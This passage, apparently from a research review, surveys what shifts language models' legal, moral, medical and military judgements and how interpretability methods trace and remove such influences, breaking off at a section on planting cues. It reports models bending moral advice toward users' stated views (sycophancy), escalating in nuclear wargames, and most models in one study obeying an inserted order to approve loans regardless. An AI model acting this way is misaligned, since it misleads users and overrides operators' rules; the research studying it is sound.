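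The method can tolerate random errors. The May study added random noise that changed the stated probabilities by about 10% on average, and the recovered cost ratios moved by no more than 2.5%. A consistent bias distorts the ratios much more. Suppose a model starts referring patients when it treats their risk as 40%, but it always reports that risk as 10%. The recovered ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which makes the model look very cautious about missing emergencies, although its real ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Passing both tests would not rule out this distortion, because the tests only check that the reports and decisions could have come from someone who believed the reports.

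If we don't assume that the model's risk estimate is what it believes, a clinic can still use the estimate to rank patients and can set a threshold on it using cases its own doctors have reviewed. The recovered ratio still summarises when the model refers people. But the clinic can't tell whether the model missed the man's heart attack because it underestimated the risk or because it gave too little weight to missing a heart attack, and these faults need different fixes. Stating in the prompt how serious each kind of error is may help with the second fault, but it won't give the model medical knowledge it lacks.

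## Factors found to move legal, moral and military judgements

Many legal, moral and military questions have no later outcome to check a model's verdict against. That makes it harder to say which factors should affect the verdict than when a hospital sends a patient home and can usually find out later whether the patient had a heart attack.

### Precedent and sympathy in a war crimes appeal

The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 American federal judges a simulated appeal, adapted from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the appeal depended on whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it. Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o in *Judge AI*.

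The experiment varies the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant is. Each judge saw one of two real earlier decisions, one favouring the conviction and the other favouring its reversal. In one version of the case, the defendant regrets the violence and works for reconciliation after the war, and in the other he ridicules the tribunal. Precedent is legally relevant. Later remorse is not supposed to be, although a judge could argue that it bears on what the defendant intended at the time.

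Posner and Saran ran each of the four combinations 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the effects and differences Posner and Saran report. The students were law students in a follow-up by Spamann and Klöhn.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
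| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Precedent changed GPT-4o's rate by 22 percentage points, while sympathy changed it by 6, which was not statistically significant. For the judges, precedent had no significant effect, but an unsympathetic defendant raised the rate by an estimated 35 points. Nearly all of that increase comes from the first row, as sympathy made a difference of only 5 points when the precedent favoured reversal. There were also only about eight judges per combination. The evidence that sympathy sways judges is therefore much weaker than the contrast with GPT-4o suggests.

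Posner and Saran deny that the model was the better judge, because it decided cases as students did, and few people would want students as judges. Their argument assumes that experienced judges are right when they depart from precedent. Someone who thinks judges should apply the law as written could read the same table as favouring the model.

The researchers also tried six prompts meant to bring the model closer to the judges. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 federal judges, it predicted 17 or 18 votes for the conviction in every version. When they told it to take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. The model predicted that two of the five fictional judges in a famous legal thought experiment would free the sympathetic defendant, but it upheld his conviction every time they told it to adopt one of those judges' philosophies.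 Telling it to imagine itself as a subject in a social science experiment changed nothing.

Only one prompt produced a sympathy effect. It cast the model as a legal scholar assessing whether the trial court had been correct, and it also strengthened the effect of precedent. Posner and Saran say this made the model more like a human judge, but they report that it agreed with the sympathetic man's conviction more often, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

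Fourteen reruns covered GPT-4o at other temperatures and six more models. Precedent had the expected effect in 13 of them. Sympathy had the expected effect in three and the reverse effect in one, all four with models that could take in the full documents. GPT-4o had received summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, and Posner and Saran suggest that these lost subtle cues about the defendant. A difference between the models seems a more likely explanation, because those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. These results all come from a single case, so the idea that models follow precedent is a hypothesis that needs testing on other cases.

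### What a word ordinarily means

American courts often interpret a contract or statute by asking how ordinary speakers would understand it. In one dispute, the question was whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models about the word and argued in an opinion that their enormous training data lets them predict how people use words. He later described them more cautiously, as an aid alongside dictionaries. The scholars Hoffman and Arbel defend the practice by arguing that the models need not be perfectly accurate, as long as they are harder to misuse than the alternatives.

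In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, each already judged by about 30 people. They worded the question in nine ways, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you disagree that John is covered". They read each answer from the probabilities of the first token, so the results describe the models' intuitions. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model's judgement was "covered" for at least one wording and "not covered" for at least one other. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of "covered" judgements differed by 46 percentage points between asking whether it agreed that John was covered and asking whether it agreed that he was not.

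The first figure is a strict measure, because one differing answer among the nine forms counts as a failure, and some forms contain double negatives, which people also find hard. The plain yes/no question gave the model's minority answer in only 9% of combinations, compared with 61% for "do you disagree". GPT-4 gave the same judgement in at least eight of the nine forms for 68 of the 138 disputes. A judge who asked a plain question would therefore get a steadier answer than the first figure suggests.

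A model's answer would not necessarily be the public's. GPT-4 with the plain question matched the human data best, but it predicted the majority view only 83% of the time, even with a cut-off fitted to that data. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. GPT-4 is obsolete and most of the other models were small, so newer models may well do better. The sensitivity to wording is harder to attribute to old or small models, because Huang found sizeable response biases in models from 2026. This sensitivity also directly undercuts Hoffman and Arbel's defence, because a lawyer can keep rewording the question until the model gives the answer the client wants.

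### Adding a reason to break a rule

Some features of a moral dilemma ought to matter, or at least do matter to people. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took 302 of the ambiguous dilemmas that Scherrer and colleagues had written. In one, a gang holds hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They then made up to three changed versions of each dilemma. One spells out the good that breaking the rule would do, one describes the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. The effect of a change is:

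shift = p(breaking the rule | changed dilemma) − p(breaking the rule | original dilemma)

The study tested 22 models with reasoning switched off and averaged the results over question forms and answer orders, which removes much of the effect of wording. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strongly favoured the rule in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so a good score on a fixed set of dilemmas is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a new detail. Turning reasoning on made little difference.

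A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts similar in size to the models', but the factors ranked differently. People's judgements shifted most when the victim was someone close (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5) and when consequences were stated (8.3). For most models, stated consequences had the largest effect.

These shifts may be reasonable, since every added detail gives a reason to break the rule, and many people think they owe more to their children than to strangers. Some of the shift could also come from adding any text about the victims, whatever its content, because the comparison is with the shorter original rather than with a version that has an equally long neutral addition.

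In the hostage case, following the rule against killing also means doing nothing. A model's apparent commitment to the rule may therefore partly reflect *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by failing to act. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that language models avoid action in moral dilemmas even more than people do. If "yes" stands for acting, the model's answers may also reflect a bias toward the word "no", so a test of omission bias needs the kind of balancing that Huang used.

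### Moral advice over several turns

People who ask for advice rarely present the whole dilemma at once. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A scripted user described the situation and gave one argument for an action and one against it. They varied the order of the arguments, whether they came in one message or two, whether the user stated a view, and whether the user later added something relevant or an irrelevant remark about the weather. The models reasoned before replying, and another model scored their advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

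Talk of the weather had no effect on the models' advice. A relevant new fact moved it by up to 0.66 points on average, as it should. When the user stated a view at the start, the GPT and Gemini models' advice shifted towards that view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude's advice did not shift significantly. Some individual shifts were much larger, at up to 1.5 points. Models also wrote more text that excused the user's preferred choice, so their arguments changed along with their conclusions. Tennant and colleagues call this *moral deliberative sycophancy*.

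The order of the arguments mattered more. Reversing it flipped the recommendation for or against the action in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The later argument usually had more influence, but only when the two came in separate messages. Giving the arguments in separate messages instead of together changed the recommendation in 10% to 24% of cases.

Some of these reversals are probably chance. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, and hosted models can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero. A small change in score is enough to move a dilemma across the midpoint of the scale if it was scored near there. But random variation would not consistently favour the last argument, so the order effect looks real even if the percentages are too high.

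### When a sad story changes nothing

Emotional detail shifted judgements in the moral dilemmas by several points, but it had almost no effect in *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026). The paper tested eight models on nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage, each with explicit rules. In one case, an applicant wants to refinance a mortgage but has a credit score of 672, and the rules require at least 680. One version adds the applicant's harrowing story of hardship. Another adds a neutral passage of about the same length, on a topic such as a botanical garden. A third raises the score to 700, which should reverse the decision.

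Over 14,618 responses, the story changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral text (interval −1.7 to 1.4). More intense stories had no larger effect than mild ones. The result held when Chun and Elkins removed the instruction to ignore such material. Putting the story among the facts of the case shifted the rate by 2.3 points, which could be chance. The models did respond to other text in the prompt, since seven of the eight followed an inserted order to approve regardless.

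The added text is relevant in the hostage dilemma, which has no agreed answer, because the victims' suffering is a reason to act. In the loan case, the correct answer depends only on a number, so the story is irrelevant by design. The dilemmas are also borderline cases and the loans are clear ones, so the same emotional pull could visibly change answers to the dilemmas but not to the loan cases.

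This narrows the "paradox" considerably. Chun and Elkins have good evidence that a hardship story won't persuade a model to approve an applicant who misses a clear threshold, but little evidence about cases where the officer has discretion, which is where a human officer's sympathy would matter most. They claim the effect is about a hundred times smaller in models than in people, but the human figures come from published studies of other tasks. In two of the three grade appeals, the models reached the right new decision only 44% and 55% of the time even when the evidence changed, so a story's failure to change those decisions is weak evidence of robustness.

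### A measure of appetite for risk

Eric Jing Du, an engineer at the University of Florida, wants to know whether models have stable attitudes to risk. gHale (2026), in *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations*, reports that his work partly aims to align people with AI tools in combat. The corresponding paper, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, received funding from the US Air Force's research office, but none of its tasks is military. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through wind, triaged patients and managed an investment portfolio.

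In each task, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and its decision went on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. Sun and colleagues then estimated the average decision, E(x), at each level of perceived danger x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

risk attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

A score near 1 means the model stays cautious however safe it rates the situation, and a score near 5 means the opposite. Like the cost ratio in triage, the measure is meant to separate how dangerous a model rates a situation from how it acts on that rating.

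Sun and colleagues report that six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in triage and investing, and that five of them kept it in the drone task too. The sixth, Grok 4, flew the drone most aggressively but was the most cautious in the other two tasks. With Grok included, the correlation between the drone task and either of the others is 0.33 and not significant. One model in six is a large exception to a claimed general trait. The drone task is also the weakest measure, because the models rated the danger after the flight, once its outcome was known.

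Newer models may differ less in this respect. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that leading 2026 models are more consistent and closer to risk-neutral than older ones. They attribute this to the models more often calculating each option's expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

### Nuclear crises: the country, the framing and the clock

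*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios and varies which country the model is advising. Half of the scenarios concern escalation and offer five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered 9,514 prompts five times each, with the options in a new random order every time.

The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their escalation answers, and almost all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when the country was North Korea. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response raised the rate for three models. Jensen and colleagues point out that advising different countries differently may be sound strategy, and their design doesn't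 separate sound strategy from stereotype.

All five runs agreed on 43% of the escalation prompts, close to the roughly 44% expected from a model that picked its most frequent option 85% of the time on every prompt. But at least four runs agreed on only 67% of the prompts, compared with 84% for such a model, so answers to some prompts were much less stable than that. The order of the options changed between runs, which may explain part of the disagreement.

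In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games against each other. The models wrote an assessment and a forecast before choosing their moves simultaneously. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation was 175 (nuclear posturing) in the open-ended games and 900 in the deadline games, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Claude's median was around 850 in both. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times because a rule that simulates accidents had raised the level it chose. No model chose any of the eight concession options in any game.

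A deadline is a plausible cause, but Payne did not compare otherwise identical crises with and without one, and the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes. Payne acknowledges this and argues that the models behaved consistently across scenarios, but with seven scenarios and a handful of games for each pairing, the evidence is suggestive at best. The opponent may also have mattered. GPT-5.2 went from 0–3 without a deadline to 3–0 with one against Claude, and from 0–1 to 3–2 against Gemini. What opponents had learned seems to have mattered too, since those that had seen GPT-5.2 hold back still predicted restraint on the turn it struck.

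Earlier work offers little evidence on how the starting conditions of a crisis affect models' decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wargame study in which five older models started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Escalation occurred in all three scenarios, with no predictable pattern.

The effect of information is even harder to isolate. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) gave models only what was known at successive moments of the 2026 Middle East conflict. Their forecasts shifted from quick containment towards a wider, exhausting war. But the war was changing along with the models' information, so the study shows how their forecasts developed without testing how information affects them.

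### What a game can show about real use

A game can show, before anyone relies on a model, that a factor can change its decisions. If a deadline makes a passive model aggressive in a simulation, a defence ministry has reason to test deadlines in its own prompts. The game can't show how often the model would do this in a real crisis. The designers choose the stakes, the available moves and what counts as winning, and a model may treat a nuclear strike as a game move rather than a real attack. Payne's tournament also had no human players, so it can't show whether people under the same rules would have refused to concede.

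The model's role also matters. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is more likely to summarise intelligence or draft options for a commander than to command. For that use, disagreement between a model's runs in the benchmark may matter more than its record in the tournament, because an officer may well consult the model only once.

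### Which effects are large, and which are well established

The studies use different scales, so the order of this table, from the strongest effect to the weakest, is approximate.

| Factor | Size of effect | How well replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in a nuclear crisis | Median peak escalation from 175 to 900 for GPT-5.2, little change for Claude | One set of 21 games, with deadlines tied to scenarios |
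| Form of the question | Up to 46 points in a legal test | Many models and studies, in law, medicine and moral choice |
| Legal precedent | 22 points for GPT-4o | 13 of 14 reruns, all on one case |
| Order of arguments across messages | 13–22% of recommendations reversed | Four models in one study |
| Consequences, suffering or close ties in a dilemma | Mostly 5–15 points | Nearly all of 22 models in one study |
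| User's stated moral view | 2–6.5% of the scale | Three of four models |
| Sympathy for a defendant | 6 points for GPT-4o, not significant | Inconsistent across reruns |
| Emotional story where a rule decides | −0.1 points | Eight models in one study |

The country a model advises ranks roughly in the middle for strength of evidence. Its effect went in the same direction in seven of eight models, but the finding comes from only one study. The form of the question has by far the strongest evidence, yet nobody would defend it as a reason for a verdict. The effects of answer labels in moral dilemmas and of list position in hiring fit the same pattern.

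The deadline may have the largest effect of these factors, and in the most dangerous setting, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Researchers could test it properly with fairly modest resources by running each of Payne's crises many times with the deadline and many times without it, keeping every other sentence the same.

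## Tracing a factor's influence inside the network

Varying one factor at a time can show that it changes a model's decisions, but not how. With an open-weight model, researchers can also change the activations partway through a run to look for the layers and tokens through which a factor affects the decision, and sometimes to block its influence.

### Copying activations from one run to another

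Suppose the clinic finds that its model answers "emergency" less often when the person with the tight chest is a woman. The clinic writes two messages that are identical except that one says "man" and the other "woman". For each, it measures D, the logit for "emergency" minus the logit for "routine". D is 1.2 for the man and 0.4 for the woman (invented numbers).

*Patching* can help locate the source of this difference. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as an experiment with two prompts and three forward passes:

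1. Run the man's message and save the activations at every layer and token.
2. Run the woman's message and record D.
3. Run the woman's message again, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one token with those saved from the man's run. The remaining layers then work from the altered activations.

The share of the difference that follows the copied activations is:

share = (D_patched − D_woman) / (D_man − D_woman)

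If D rises to 1.0, the share is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The clinic repeats the third run for every layer and token, which might give shares like these (also invented):

| Where the clinic copies | "man" / "woman" | "chest" | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After layer 15 | 35% | 10% | 50% |
| After the last layer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first and last rows would be the same for any typical chat model. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at one word, so copying that word's activations recreates the man's run. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the last token alone. Only the layers in between are informative, where the shares need not add up to 100%.

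The clinic can also patch parts of a layer. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which bring in information from other tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token separately. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend starting with whole layers and then narrowing down.

### What a patch can miss

Copying activations from the man's run into the woman's tests whether they are *sufficient* to produce the man's verdict, while copying the other way tests whether they are *necessary* for it. If either of two heads can raise the logit for "emergency" on its own, disrupting one has no effect because the other still works. A test of necessity therefore finds neither head, while a test of sufficiency finds both. If the model needs both heads at once, the results are reversed.

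Some networks also have backup components that take over when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so a patch would show less than a third of the original component's effect.

Patching one place at a time can also miss interactions. A head that adds 0.5 to D might add less once an earlier head has also changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, looked for such interactions in three models. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both places together. But in a well-studied part of the small model GPT-2, changing an earlier head typically altered a later head's effect by only 2.6%. Single patches may therefore be adequate in some cases, but confirming this requires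 a joint patch.

A patch also needs controls. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which studies demographic identity, describes three: copying a run's activations back into the same run, copying activations from an unrelated group, and shuffling the copied numbers. The first should change nothing. If the other two have as large an effect as the real patch, the effect probably comes from disturbing the network rather than from the copied information.

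Even a well-controlled patch traces only what differs between the two messages. It misses components that process the tightness on the stairs identically in both runs, however much they contribute to the verdict.

### Where one model represents sex and race

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applied patching to medical text, using one general-purpose open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct. When the model was asked to describe a typical patient with multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients it invented were women, compared with about 76% of real patients.

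They took the MLP activations for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied them into the request, one layer and token at a time. To measure the effect, they used a *rewrite score*:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability that the model writes "Male" as the patient's gender. If the patch raises p from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.5, because 0.53 is halfway between 0.06 and 1. Across six diseases, the score was highest when the patch was applied at layer 18, in the middle of the network, on the last token of the disease's name.

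However, copying the activations at their normal strength did not flip the patients' gender. Doubling them flipped it in every description, with little effect on the quality of the text. An activation twice its usual size may not occur in ordinary use, so this is stronger evidence that layer 18 can control gender than that it normally does. The reverse patch is better evidence of normal control because it worked at normal strength. When Ahsan and colleagues copied activations from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, into a request about colon cancer, the share of female patients rose from 8% to 96%.

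Race was harder to change. Patches had an effect at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, but patching a single layer had less effect than it had for gender, even with scaling. Patching 11 neighbouring layers together worked better. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of race is more spread out. That is plausible, but patching 11 layers is a stronger intervention and might have had more effect even if the representation were not more spread out.

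They then tested a clinical judgement, using 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety. They removed the words that revealed the patient's sex and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. Patching in "Female" instead of "Male" raised the share of patients judged at risk by 3.5 percentage points (±2.2 over four wordings of the question). Patching in "Black" instead of "White" raised it by 8.25 points (±5.8).

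When the prompt stated the patient's group, the gaps were 3.6 and 4.3 points. The patch therefore reproduced the effect of stating gender almost exactly but produced about twice the effect of stating race. This makes the race patch a doubtful substitute for a patient's race, and its wide margin is another reason for caution. The gender gap is also not necessarily all a fault, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women.

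Other factors seem to enter at other depths. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patched between prompts worded in ways associated with women and with men, and found the largest effects in the first eight layers. But the shift in the output was about 6.5 in those layers and still 5.4 at layer 22, so the effect was not confined to the early layers.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

The individual numbers in a token's activations are often hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that rewrites them as a longer list of *features*, most of which are zero for any given token. In the simplest version, it computes the features z from the activations x and then rebuilds x from them:

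z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while penalising large values of z, which keeps most features at zero. One autoencoder for Gemma 3 4B turns 2,560 numbers per token into 16,384 features. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, and they can then increase its value or set it to zero.

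The labels given to features can be misleading. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found that a feature labelled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. They also found features in two Gemma 2 models that responded both to mentions of Black patients and to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

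Turning up this "Black" feature made both models judge more patients likely to become belligerent. The share rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up the corresponding "white" features changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. Part of the effect may have come through the text the models wrote, because the prompt told them to write the patient's race before answering.

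Setting race features to zero did much less. Ahsan and Wallace compared notes that differed only in the patient's stated race, on five combinations of model and medical task. Zeroing seven to nine race features had no effect on the racial gap in three combinations and narrowed the gap in logits in the other two, by 0.05 from 0.51 and by 0.03 from 0.18. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of the five. Amplifying the "Black" feature can change a verdict, but most of the ordinary effect of race on these tasks evidently doesn't depend on the zeroed features.

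### From the patient's story to the answer letter

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used such features to study why the answer format changes triage results. They gave 60 of the triage cases to Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. Both formats used the same patient story, but the multiple-choice version added 50 to 60 tokens of instructions after it.

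In each model, they picked three features that respond to medical text. Under both formats, these features almost always peaked inside the patient's story. None of them was active at the last token before the answer letter in any of the 60 cases. A tool that describes activations in words, available only for the 12B model, produced similar results. Its descriptions of the story were mainly about medicine, while its descriptions of that last token were mainly about the multiple-choice format and secondarily about medicine.

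The researchers also trained probes to tell whether a case might need emergency care. The table gives the AUROC:

| Model | Story, letter format | Story, free text | Decision token, letter format | Decision token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the format affects how the model turns its assessment into an answer, not the assessment itself. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models process text from left to right, so the story's activations cannot be changed by instructions that come after it. Much of the similarity between the first two columns is therefore guaranteed, as the paper acknowledges.

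The drop at the decision token is also about the same under both formats, so it cannot by itself explain why the answers differ. The medical features were not among the 20 most active at that token in free text either. Qwen3-8B still chose an acceptable letter in 45 of the 60 cases, although the probe detected almost no urgency just before the letter. The information must have reached the answer in a form the probe missed, perhaps because the Qwen autoencoder fails to reconstruct about a third of the activations at that layer.

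The two formats do activate different features at the decision token, with hardly any overlap in either Gemma model. Features that peak on the multiple-choice instructions accounted for more than 91% of the direct contributions to the letters' logits there. But when the researchers altered features linked to the format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. Patching between the decision tokens of the two formats would be a better causal test, and the researchers name it as the next step.

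Basu and colleagues had a similar failure when they tried to correct missed hazards. They found 3,695 features in Qwen 2.5 7B associated with hazardous cases, and set the top 20 to the levels typical of hazards the model had caught. This corrected no missed hazards and lost no correct detections. Their autoencoder may have been part of the problem, because they trained it on only 400 cases and it was not very sparse, averaging 1,455 active features per token.

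The same study tested Steerling-8B, a model built to route its computation through named medical concepts. Turning off the concepts most associated with each hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 of the missed hazards and lost 29 of the correct detections. Changing a concept may therefore only disturb the model, even when the concept has a name and a fixed place in the network.

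### Neurons that respond to race

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied individual MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B rather than training an autoencoder. They trained probes for race and ethnicity on the final layer, then searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They kept the neurons associated with words related to the race or ethnicity being probed.

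They found many such neurons, each covering part of a concept. One Llama neuron was linked to Chinese places and another to Chinese surnames. In clinical notes, neurons found through explicit labels were linked to words like "Asian" and "African". Those found through indirect cues, such as a patient's need for an interpreter, were linked more to countries and regions, such as Russia and the Caribbean. Every model had some neurons linked to slurs or colonial terms.

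The models then had to infer a patient's race from a sentence that contained only indirect cues. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen's most common error was the same, while Mistral more often classified White patients as Black. Hu and colleagues reversed the sign of the relevant neurons' activations and multiplied them by five. Doing this to the neurons identified from explicit labels eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models and raised the share of correct answers on these cases to 100% for Qwen, 75% for Mistral and about 80% for Llama. Changing the neurons identified from indirect cues had less effect, even in Llama, where they were the more active group. A neuron's activity therefore doesn't show how much it influences the verdict.

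The method may correct bias less well than these results suggest. The neurons sit close to the output and are linked to the words the model has to choose among, so suppressing them may just stop the model from writing "Asian", which leaves only two other options. The reported success rates also cover only cases the models had got wrong, so they don't show how many correct answers the same change would make wrong. And the task was to name the patient's race, not to make a decision about treatment.

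A poor choice of neurons can also reverse a bias. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) selected neurons by how much their response differed between demographic groups, ignoring the direction of the difference. As it set more of these neurons to zero, the overall bias changed sign.

### Removing a direction

If a factor corresponds to a direction in the activations, one can remove it by *projection*, as Jang and colleagues did with a probe. Here the edit changes the model's own activations as it runs. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and x · u is how far the activations x extend along it, then:

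x′ = x − (x · u) u

A gentler version moves every case to the same neutral value b instead of to zero:

x′ = x − (x · u − b) u

For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1), then x · u = 2.6. Full removal gives (1.44, −1.08). If b is 2, the midpoint between the two groups' averages, the gentler edit gives (2.64, 0.52), which is much closer to the original. Both edits give every case the same value along u, so the later layers can no longer use u to tell the groups apart.

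In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested the gentler edit on hiring decisions. With a simple prompt that warned against bias, four open models invited Black and White candidates to interview at rates within 2 percentage points of each other. Adding Meta's name, location and description of its culture raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Wherever a clear bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates, and it persisted when the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity.

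Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and gender from a separate set of short, artificial cases. They then applied the edit at every layer and token while the open models screened real résumés. The gaps fell to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In early trials, reducing the directions fully to zero had severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

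The edit also worked when the only cue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black or a mostly White college. These colleges may also differ in prestige, but the direction used in the edit came from texts about race, so the removal of the gap is good evidence that inferred race had influenced the decisions. Because the edit covered the whole network, it does not show where in the network this happened. The researchers could not edit the three commercial models, so it is unknown whether the correction would work on them.

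### Whether a correction survives a new prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with smaller models. They asked Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B to decide on college and job applications in which only the name suggested the applicant's race. Telling the models not to discriminate often made the bias worse, or made them accept or reject nearly everyone.

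The researchers searched for a *race subspace*, a set of directions in which swapping two applicants' values has the same effect on the verdict as swapping their names. In Gemma's best layer, the two kinds of swap gave the same verdict about 85% of the time. They then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races.

Their bias score is the standard deviation of a model's yes-or-no decisions across four races for the same qualifications, averaged over applications, on a scale from 0 to 50. For Gemma, the averaging lowered it from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. They next tried the subspace found in admissions on three new settings:

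| New setting | Original score | Race averaged | Best comparison edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| Race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

The comparison edits either removed random directions or averaged everything in the layer. In the last row, averaging everything worked almost as well as editing the race subspace, so targeting that subspace added little. Even in hiring, removing 500 random directions produced much of the improvement.

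The middle row's apparent success is misleading because, with the bulleted list, the edited model accepted only 1% to 5% of applicants from each race, compared with 37% to 44% before the edit. A model that rejects everyone gets a perfect bias score of zero. In the original hiring task, removing the race subspace entirely made the model reject everyone.

Several differences could explain why the edit by Karvonen and Marks carried over better. Their models were larger, and they changed one direction each for race and gender at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan changed 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions at a single layer. A change that large could easily affect how the model processes an applicant's grades as well as the name. A clinic that edits sex out of its triage model should therefore check both how many patients the edited model sends to the emergency department and the gap between men and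 women, and repeat both checks whenever it rewrites the prompt.

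## Whether models can report what moved them

Factorial experiments and patching take many runs and someone to design them. A clinic would find it easier to ask its model why it called the man's case routine, or to read the reasoning it wrote, but earlier results give reason to doubt both kinds of explanation. Removing a news article could change a forecast without visibly changing the reasoning, and the costs GPT-5 described fitted its decisions worse than the costs inferred from its choices. Researchers can test a model's reports more directly by planting a factor themselves, so that they know what moved the answer.

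### Planting a cue

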